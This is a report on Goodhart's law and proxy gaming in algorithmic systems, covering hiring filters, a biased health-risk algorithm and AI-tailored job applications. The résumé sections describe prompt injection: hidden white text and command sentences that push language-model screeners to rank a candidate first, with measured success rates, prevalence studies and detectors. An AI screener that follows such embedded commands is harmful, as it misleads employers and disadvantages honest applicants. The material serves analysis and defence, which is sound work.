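# Goodhart's law and proxy gaming in deployed algorithmic systems: from hiring filters to search ranking

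## What Goodhart's law says and how a measure stops tracking its target

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people start to use it to guide decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975 about monetary policy. Critics have since applied it to exam results, hospital stays and citation counts, and it applies equally to the algorithms that filter job applications, rank web pages and help decide who gets a loan. These algorithms cannot score the thing their owners care about. For example, an applicant's file doesn't show whether they will be good at the job, so the software scores something in the file that has been associated with good work in the past.

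In this report, the *operator* is whoever runs a scoring system and acts on its output. The *target* is what the operator wants, such as a capable employee or a useful web page. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity the operator uses in its place, such as a test score or a count of links. The *subject* is the person, firm or page owner who receives the score.

### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not control it directly. Many tried instead to control a monetary aggregate, a particular count of the money in the economy. Each country chose the aggregate whose past relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central banking blog, Goodhart writes that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst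 for the aggregates the central banks had chosen. The oil shock and the boom and bust in property might explain a general decline, but they do not so easily explain why the chosen aggregates fared worst.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, it was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Others turned it into a serious principle of the social sciences.

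The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, probably before Goodhart, since versions of it go back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a social statistic carries in decisions, the stronger the temptation to tamper with it, and the more its use harms the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell's example was school testing. Achievement tests may work well under ordinary teaching, but when the scores become the goal of teaching, they stop indicating what pupils know and also distort the teaching.

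The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in her 1997 paper on audit in British universities, which drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. By "target" Strathern means a number that people are trying to hit, which is a proxy, not a target, in the terms defined above.

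These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about what happens to a correlation when an authority tries to control one of the variables, and the correlation can fail without anyone cheating. Campbell's is that a measure becomes more corrupted the more it is used, and it is the only one of the three that predicts damage to the thing measured as well as to the measure. Strathern's is the broadest and has no qualifiers such as "tend to" or "the more". Read literally, it is too strong, because a measure can lose half its worth and still be the best one available.

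Goodhart also compares his law with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes, so past data will mislead whoever plans the new policy. He thinks his law contains the core of that argument and also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Authorities that have set themselves a numerical target want to show that they hit it, so they may change their own conduct or hold back from intervening when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

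### Four mechanisms

None of the three wordings explains why a measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In their basic set-up, an operator has a goal but sees only a metric, and accepts every case whose metric exceeds some threshold. They call it a Goodhart effect when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric collapse.

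*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest. Any imperfect proxy consists of the target plus some error, so an operator who selects for high proxy scores also selects for high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player available is unlikely to be the best.

The size of the disappointment follows from a short calculation. Write *G* for the target, *N* for the error and *M* = *G* + *N* for the score, each as a distance from its own average. Suppose that *G* and *N* are independent, follow the normal bell curve and are equally variable, with a standard deviation of 1 each. Now take a subject who scores 3 above average. Nothing distinguishes *G* from *N* statistically, so the subject's 3 points give no reason to credit one of them with more than the other. Their expected values must be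 equal and must add up to 3, so each is 1.5. The general formula for normal variables gives the same answer:

expected *G*, given a score of *m* = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)) = 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

The subject is probably well above average on the target, but only by half as much as the score suggests. The true value has about a one in sixty chance of reaching 3. If the error had three times the variance of the target, the expected value would drop to 0.75.

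*Embedded Agency* calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics gives the exact amount by which to discount a score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the one form that nobody can avoid. I think both are right, but about different things. If the right discount is half, an operator who halves every candidate's score will have correct expectations, but halving doesn't change the ranking, so the same people get the job. Discounting changes who gets chosen only when the error is larger for some candidates than for others.

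Some of the breakdown that Goodhart's central banks saw may have happened without any pressure on the measure. Each bank chose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and a record that stands out from its rivals is usually partly luck, which is unlikely to last.

In the normal case, selecting on the metric still helps, because a subject who scores 3 is expected to be half a point better on the goal than one who scores 2. This result depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails make the harmful form more likely.

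In a made-up example, the target is the same as in the calculation above, and the score is exact for 99 subjects in 100, but a software fault adds 10 points to the score of the remaining one, regardless of their true value. An operator who accepts everyone scoring above 2 gets some faulty records, but about two in three of those accepted really are above 2, and the average true value of everyone accepted is about 1.6. If the operator raises the bar to 5, nearly everyone accepted has a faulty record, and the average true value falls to about zero.

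*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where nobody has checked how it relates to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. At those speeds, the wind does more damage than the reading would suggest based on ordinary days. An overly simple formula can also cause the problem. A straight line fits a curve well if the curve bends only slightly within the observed data, but strong selection pushes scores into the range where the bend matters. A discount calculated from ordinary cases doesn't protect against this error, because those cases carry little information about extreme ones.

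*Causal* Goodhart comes from the operator's intervention. A proxy and its target may be correlated because a third factor affects both, and an operator who acts on that factor, or directly on the proxy, changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated results, and who drills them in general test-taking skill, which helps on both. Once all the pupils have that skill, it no longer separates those who do well from those who do badly, so a result on one test is likely to be a weaker predictor of the result on the other.

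*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a similar case in machine learning, involving a reward model, a program that learns to predict how good an answer is. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the program may learn to favour length, and choosing answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. In the data, this would look much like ordinary regressional Goodhart. To tell the two apart, an operator would have to raise the proxy deliberately in some cases and check whether the target also rose.

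*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The category also covers agents who were offered nothing but know which metric the operator uses and act so that the selection serves their own goals. In both cases, the agent works through the other three mechanisms. It can push a score into the range where it is unreliable, add to the score's error, or break the causal link that made the score informative.

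### When subjects respond to the rule

How much harm such agents can do depends on how easily they can change their data. *Strategic classification* is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the field's standard model. It starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. A school could use that number in admissions, but it would stop being useful once parents heard of it and bought "an attic full of unread books".

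The model is a game between Jury, who represents the operator, and Contestant, who represents the subject. Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting subjects. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the data that Jury will receive, at a cost that both players know. For instance, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Contestant's payoff is the gain from acceptance minus the cost of the change. Jury's payoff is the share of subjects whom the rule classifies correctly, based on what they were before they altered anything. Because Jury commits first, it should work out how subjects will respond to each possible rule and publish the one that does best after they have responded.

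A small example shows what that involves. Let true scores run from 0 to 1, and let a subject be truly qualified at 0.6 or above. Acceptance is worth 1 to every subject, and faking costs 4 per unit of score. The *cutoff* is the score at which the decision flips from no to yes. Nobody will spend more than 1 to gain 1, so nobody will fake more than a quarter of a unit. (Let a subject who would exactly break even go ahead.)

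A cutoff at the true standard of 0.6 fails because every subject from 0.35 up finds it worthwhile to reach it. An operator who foresees this can set the cutoff 0.25 higher, at 0.85, so that only subjects from 0.6 up find it worthwhile to pass.

| True score | Cutoff at 0.6 | Cutoff at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.35 to just under 0.6 (unqualified) | Fakes up to 0.6 and gets in | Rejected, does not try |
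| 0.6 to just under 0.85 (qualified) | Gets in at no cost | Must fake up to 0.85 to get in |
| 0.85 and above (qualified) | Gets in at no cost | Gets in at no cost |

The higher cutoff restores perfect accuracy, but some qualified subjects now have to fake to be accepted. A subject at 0.7 has to spend 0.6 to get what honest treatment would have given for nothing, and a subject at exactly 0.6 spends the entire value of acceptance. Raising the cutoff shifts the spending on faking from unqualified to qualified subjects. If subjects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total stays the same, because a quarter of all subjects spend 0.5 on average under either cutoff.

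Jury's payoff does not include that burden. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that, in a closely related model, strategic behaviour hurts the operator only when the subject is unqualified. Accepting a qualified subject who manipulated the data counts as a correct decision.

The remedy also requires the operator to know how difficult faking is. Suppose the difficulty is really 5 per unit. Subjects can then add only 0.2, and a cutoff of 0.85 shuts out qualified people with true scores between 0.6 and 0.65. The problem is worse if the difficulty varies between subjects, as it presumably does when money or free time makes it easier to raise a score. With a cutoff of 0.85, someone who can fake at a difficulty of 2 per unit gets in with a true score of 0.35, while someone who faces a difficulty of 8 needs 0.725, so no single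 cutoff is right for both.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator can do nearly as well as possible, with a practical amount of data and computation, when costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each state has its own cost and moving to a higher-cost state costs the difference, as with the books. For arbitrary costs, they show that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. They also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier, which relied on assumed costs of evasion, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate.

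### Improvement, honest gaming and adversarial gaming

In the game described so far, every change of data is fake, but real subjects can also raise a score in other ways. Three terms distinguish these methods. *Improvement* is an action that raises both the proxy and the target, as when parents buy books and read them with a child, which helps the child at school. *Honest gaming* raises the proxy by truthful and permitted means without raising the target. Parents who fill the attic with books are doing this, because the books exist and no rule forbids buying them. *Adversarial gaming* raises the proxy by deception or rule-breaking, again without raising the target, as when parents report books they do not own.

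Writers in the field draw these lines in different places. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" and that bring an unintended advantage. This definition describes honest gaming, although the spammers in their experiment hardly fit it. Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" for any agent whose goals differ from the operator's, so the case of the attic full of books would count. The cobra breeders would also count, even though they delivered real dead cobras and broke no rule if the terms of the reward did not cover breeding.

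The game also models honest and adversarial gaming the same way, as changes that carry a cost, and the risk of punishment for lying only raises that cost. Real improvement does change the game. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study a version in which a subject who changes the data may really become better qualified. For a single score, they find that the most accurate cutoff lies between the naive one and the one that treats every change as fake. If each step up in the example above were real learning, the cutoff of 0.6 would make no mistakes, and it would have drawn everyone between 0.35 and 0.6 up to the standard. A separate theory addresses which rules reward real effort.

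### A proxy that failed with nobody gaming it

A proxy can also go wrong when the people it measures do nothing to influence it. Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. The target is need for care. The makers of one of the most widely used products trained its algorithm to predict a proxy for need, which was the patient's cost in the following year. This choice was common in the industry and seemed reasonable, since sicker people cost more on average.

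Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did well on its proxy, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score). But it did badly on health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital's system picked patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia showed the same pattern.

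The gap came from differences in spending; the algorithm did not use race as an input. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Spending therefore reflects both need and access to care, so an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will rank a sick patient with poor access below an equally sick patient with good access.

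Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a metric with an additional cause that the operator has ignored. The proxy was inaccurate from the start and would have remained so even if patients had done nothing to influence it. It is therefore not a Goodhart effect in their strict sense, which requires a relationship to break down under pressure.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They measured illness by counting chronic conditions, which is also only a proxy for need, though a closer one than cost.

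They then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7 per cent was. The patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for less of the total spending, 12.1 per cent compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model. According to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM, adding a prediction of chronic illness to the model cut the racial bias by 84 per cent.

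Predicting a proxy more accurately can make predictions of the real target worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the health data, which protects patients' privacy, to train two models to predict cost. One model used all 150 available variables, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra information generally improves predictions of the target when the proxy differs from it only by independent noise, as in the calculation with the score of 3. Extra information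 can do harm when the error is systematic, for example when some patients find it harder than others to see a doctor.

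## Hidden text in résumés

Many job applicants, unlike anyone in the health care example, try to influence their scores. One method, which leaves a trace in the file, is to add text that the employer's software reads but the recruiter cannot see. The target is a capable employee, and the proxy is the match between what the software finds in a résumé and what the employer has asked for.

### How a résumé becomes a score

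Employers often collect applications in an applicant tracking system, a program that stores them and follows each one through the stages of hiring. Before it can compare candidates, the program must extract text from files that differ in format and layout. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese technology group Alibaba does this. Its system converts every résumé to PDF and copies the stored text, along with the position of each piece on the page. It uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text, only for regions without stored text, such as embedded images. Because about a fifth of résumés have layouts with several columns, another program puts the pieces into reading order. A small language model then sorts the text into fields such as employer, job title, dates and degree.

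The next step compares the candidate with the job. Older systems mostly searched for keywords, while newer ones may use a language model to produce a score, a category or a ranking. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, lets recruiters choose the skills, experience and job titles they want and decide how much each one counts. The software then sorts candidates into categories from "Strong" to "Limited". Greenhouse says it never rejects anyone automatically, but a recruiter with 500 applications will probably start with those in the top category and may never reach the rest.

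A PDF stores text as characters plus directions for their position, size and colour. A PDF viewer follows these directions, but a program that extracts text can ignore them and collect only the characters. The software can therefore read text that a recruiter can't see because it is white on a white page, too small to notice, or outside the visible page. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) tested eight ways of hiding text in a PDF.

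Ordinary quality checks do not catch hidden text. Alibaba's system discards any job entry whose employer and title do not appear in the document's text, which protects against entries the language model made up. A hidden job entry would pass this check because its employer and title appear in the text.

### From keyword stuffing to prompt injection

Applicants were hiding text before employers used language models. They had reason to worry about keywords. Research described by SHRM, a US association for human resources professionals, found that screening software often rejects people who could do the job but don't exactly match an inflated list of skills. One response is to describe real experience in the employer's terms, which Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) counts as legitimate optimisation. Another is *keyword stuffing*, packing a résumé with search terms whether or not they describe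 the applicant.

Schneier (2023), in *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font*, discussed a report that applicants were copying lists of keywords, or the entire job description, into their résumés in white text, which keeps the page readable. Schneier doubted that this would get anyone a job, since people would eventually notice the missing skills. An executive at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, quoted in Fortune (2024), thought the trick did work but guessed that it might explain only 10 or 15 per cent of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

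Language models gave applicants a second use for hidden text. A model receives the employer's instructions and the résumé as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the résumé as an instruction. Planting text for this purpose is called *prompt injection*, and people also try it on web pages to influence AI search. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes applicants learning the technique from TikTok and Reddit.

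Estimates of how many applicants hide text in their résumés differ widely. Greenhouse told the newspaper that 1 per cent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick. ManpowerGroup put the figure at about 10 per cent of the résumés it scans with AI, but its head of data science said in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits. In a Greenhouse survey, 41 per cent of US job seekers admitted to it, according to Fortune (2025). The survey counted people rather than résumés, so it included anyone who had tried it even once in a hundred applications, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

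### What 196,682 résumés contained

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched real résumés for hidden text. The recruiting software company hireEZ, which employs one of the researchers, supplied the résumés after removing names and contact details. One dataset contains 83,277 résumés collected between July 2024 and November 2025 from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other contains 113,405 résumés from several providers' applicant tracking systems and goes back to July 2019.

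The researchers built two detectors for hidden text. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses fixed rules to check each piece of text's size, contrast with the background and visibility on the rendered page. A language model then judges whether a suspicious passage is an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives an image-reading model the rendered pages and the extracted text, and the model looks for words that appear only in the text. Both detectors used OpenAI's GPT-5.

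The researchers ran both detectors on the first dataset and obtained two valid results for 62,029 résumés. They then checked samples by hand:

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the visual analyzer flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

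Based on these samples, an estimated 86.1 per cent of the cascade detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7 per cent of the visual analyzer's. Zhang and colleagues still used the cascade detector for the full count because it costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the analyzer costs more than a cent.

The cascade detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1 per cent (1.19 per cent in the first dataset and 0.91 per cent in the second). Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but it also raised false alarms. If 86.1 per cent of its flags were correct in each dataset, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were real cases, or 0.9 per cent of all résumés.

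The number of missed cases is much less certain, because finding none in 100 unflagged résumés is weak evidence about something this rare. Even if 3 per cent of the unflagged résumés contained hidden manipulation, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing none. That 3 per cent would be more than 1,800 résumés, over twice as many as the cascade detector flagged among the 62,029.

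In the longer dataset, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The rate in the other dataset also fell, from around 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to about 1 per cent in late 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which describes 2024 but omits the later decline. The estimated number of such résumés in the matching product kept growing, however, because the total number of résumés grew. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

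Most of the hidden text was plain data, such as lists of skills, which made up 90.5 per cent of the cases in the first dataset and 95.7 per cent in the second. Some applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advert. Only around 140 résumés in total, or one in 1,400, contained a command aimed at a language model. The researchers call both hidden data and hidden commands "prompt injection", which is easy to misread. Ahead of the paper's presentation at the USENIX Security Symposium, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* that 1 per cent of résumés contained "hidden instructions".

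Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden data, such as skills, may work better than hidden commands. When software sorts a résumé into fields, a hidden skill can end up in the skills field and count towards the match, while a command may get lost because there is no field for it. This would also explain why people were already hiding text in 2019, before language-model screening was common.

The manual check confirmed that the résumés contained text that people could not easily see and that looked like an attempt to manipulate screening. It did not establish whether the claims in that text were false, and some of these applicants may have had the skills they listed there.

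The study counts attempts but does not show whether they led to interviews. The résumé data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test live screening systems.

### What an added sentence does to a ranking

Some applicants report success with hidden prompts. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. But she sent the two sets at different times, and people with success stories are more likely to appear in an article about the trick.

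In a controlled test described in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an advert for an IT support job and had it rank ten synthetic résumés. They used a similar pool, in which all ten candidates had five years of experience, and a mixed pool, in which five had five years and five had ten. They then added one sentence to a résumé and measured how many places the résumé rose. The sentence either praised the candidate or commanded the model to treat the candidate as the best, and neither version mentioned a new qualification. They repeated each single-résumé test 100 times, in random order, with two models.

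| Résumé with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pool | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

*Average number of places gained*

The average place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. In the similar pool, either sentence produced an average gain close to that maximum with DeepSeek-V3.2. Praise rarely changed GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the command often did.

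Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the effect on average. This is true of praise, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 the command raised candidates in the mixed pool by an average of 4.2 places, about the same as in the similar pool. The more experienced candidates gained only two places because they were already near the top. The less experienced candidates gained 6.5 places on average, which must have put many of them above people with twice their experience.

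The researchers also tested what happens when several candidates add the sentence. Wherever it had helped, the advantage shrank as more candidates added it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the similar pool, the advantage was close to zero once about 80 per cent had added the sentence.

Some of this collapse is arithmetic. If *k* candidates out of ten add the sentence and it works perfectly, they take the top *k* places and gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places each. That is 4.5 places when one candidate adds it, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. A small average gain therefore doesn't show that the model has become harder to fool, since a perfect trick used by eight candidates would still always put the two honest ones last.

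Real applicants are far from that point. If 1 per cent of résumés contain hidden text, a candidate who uses it in a random pool of ten has about a 9 per cent chance of facing at least one rival who also uses it.

The experiment has clear limits. It covered one job, measured quality only by years of experience and gave the models the résumés as raw text, so it did not test whether the added sentence would remain after a résumé was sorted into fields. It also tested sentences that gave praise or commands, while most real hidden text consists of keywords. The models it used were GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek has since replaced with a newer generation.

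Newer models can be vulnerable too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. When the prompt included no protection, three of the four often followed commands inside résumés. Neither experiment tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### Comparing the page with the file

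In the game between Jury and Contestant, an operator could compensate for faking by raising the cutoff, because every extra point took the subject some effort. This doesn't work against hidden text, since hiding fifty skills takes hardly more effort than hiding one. The operator has to make hidden text ineffective or risky to use.

An operator can tell the model that the résumé is evidence to assess and that it must ignore any instructions inside it. The operator can also mark where the résumé begins and ends, or put a special character between its words. Roy and colleagues found that separating the résumé from the instructions could cut the rate at which models followed embedded commands from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent, though results varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the commands once it had a warning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them when a special character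 separated the résumé's words.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from an earlier test based on 1,000 LinkedIn profiles. Defences written into the prompt reduced successful attacks by only 10.1 per cent and raised false rejections by 12.5 per cent. A model that ignores every command can still credit a candidate for a hidden list of skills, because the list looks like normal evidence.

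The main defence against both kinds is to compare what a person sees with what the machine extracts. Murray's PhantomLint first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble commands to a model. When it finds one, it renders that part of the page as an image, reads the image with OCR and checks whether any words are missing. This works however the text was hidden. The tool found the hidden prompt in all 64 PDF résumés in Murray's collection of real examples, but Murray had found these by searching the web for typical phrases, so they may have been easy to detect.

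PhantomLint's main weakness here is its first step, which picks out only text that resembles a command. A hidden list of programming languages doesn't, so the tool never compares it with the page. It would miss most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found. Other detectors that look only at the wording have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose ones on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. One caught 7 of the 100, another caught 5, and the third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the other résumés. The researchers' own detectors avoid this problem by looking for hidden text of any kind and judging its purpose afterwards.

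False alarms are rare among all résumés but common among the flagged ones. PhantomLint wrongly flagged 3 of 3,257 academic papers, or 0.092 per cent. In two of them, the OCR misread letters from outside the English alphabet, and the third contained deliberately tiny print. Such misreadings could matter for applicants whose names or former employers' names contain those letters.

The cascade detector wrongly flagged about 110 of the 62,029 résumés, or less than 0.2 per cent. Because real cases are rare, these errors still made up one in seven of the résumés it flagged. The causes included decorative text, unusual headers and watermark fragments left by file converters. The visual analyzer sometimes labelled plainly visible text as hidden.

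An employer could act only when both detectors flag a case. In the sample of 100 such cases, every flag was correct, but this rule would miss more than a quarter of the cases that at least one detector correctly flagged.

Mistakes matter because some recruiters reject applicants over hidden text. One recruiter who spoke to the New York Times finds it almost every week and turns those applicants down. ManpowerGroup's head of data science told Dodds that the applicant may not be responsible, since a recruiter or a résumé service could have added the text.

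A gentler option is to delete any text a reader couldn't see and score the rest, so the employer doesn't have to judge anyone's intent. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) includes this step in a larger defence, but the only test used 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screener.

None of these comparisons can catch a lie written in visible text. If an applicant invents a job and lists it in ordinary black type, the text on the page matches the text in the file. The comparisons also miss visible keyword stuffing and honest applications that a chatbot has polished to suit the screener.

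## Job applications written with AI

When an applicant uses a chatbot to fit a truthful cover letter to a job advert, there is no hidden text for checks to detect, but such letters can still make it harder for an employer to choose well. The target is again a capable worker, and the proxy is *tailoring*, or how closely a letter fits the job.

### Why a tailored letter was informative

In 1973 the American economist Michael Spence argued that an action can reveal a candidate's quality if it is easier for good candidates than for the rest. Economists call such an action a *signal*. A tailored letter is one example. A programmer who has built several online shops can quickly see from an advert for a similar project what the work involves, while someone who has never built one needs longer to write anything as specific.

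Suppose that half of all applicants are able, and that sending a tailored letter instead of a standard one is worth $10 to any applicant because it improves their chance of getting the job. Writing it takes $5 worth of an able applicant's time and $15 worth of anyone else's. Only able applicants will write one, so an employer can conclude that anyone who sends a tailored letter is able, even if the letter itself contains no evidence of skill.

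Now a chatbot lets both able and less able applicants produce a tailored letter without effort. Everyone sends one, half of the senders are able, and the employer learns nothing from the letters about who is able, even though nobody has lied. An able applicant cannot regain the advantage by working harder on the letter if the chatbot's version looks just as good.

This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law. Tailoring an application used to take effort, which was easier for more able applicants, but a chatbot can tailor one without the applicant's ability or effort. By this report's definitions, using a chatbot this way is honest gaming, although many applicants would call it help with writing.

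### What tailoring was worth on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

The measure of tailoring came from a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, which graded each proposal on nine questions worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. Five questions were about the specific job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal got no points for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small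 sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

The website also recorded how long each worker took between opening the advert and applying. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers took only about a minute and a half on average, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals. This held even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same worker.

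Employers valued tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another had the same advantage as a bid about $26 lower. The job-specific questions accounted for this advantage. Employers showed no clear willingness to pay for the general qualities, which a worker could describe once and paste into every application.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
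|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The first row understates the change because scores were more spread out in 2024, so a standard deviation covered more points. The value of a single point fell by almost two-thirds. The wider spread also means that the proposals had not all become alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

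The last row covers only workers who got the job, and the outcome is whether they finished it with a top rating. The later period had far fewer of these workers (1,659, compared with 8,185), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a relationship nearly as strong as the earlier one.

The time a worker spent on the application remained informative. Other things equal, doubling that time was associated with about a 3.5-point higher chance of a five-star job before ChatGPT and a 3.2-point higher chance in 2024. Employers can't see how long a worker spent. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were on average less tailored. If the site published the time, workers could presumably inflate it by leaving the advert open.

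These results come from comparing two periods that also differed in other ways. The average job attracted 29 applications in the first period and 63 in the second, and language models may have changed which tasks employers outsource.

### A market without letters

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

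These two figures come from the model rather than from observation. The simulated market is also more extreme than the real market of 2024, where tailoring kept some of its value. The researchers did not measure ability directly but inferred it from each worker's bids and effort, assuming that effort comes more easily to able workers.

Without letters, workers compete mainly on price, and in the fitted model able workers tend to need somewhat higher pay to take a job. The other information employers can see, including reputation, explains only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. In the simulation, average wages fall by 5 per cent, and workers as a group are worse off even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers gain very slightly because they pay less, although they hire weaker workers. If that is right, the operator of a failing proxy may have little financial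 reason to replace it.

### A second look at the same website

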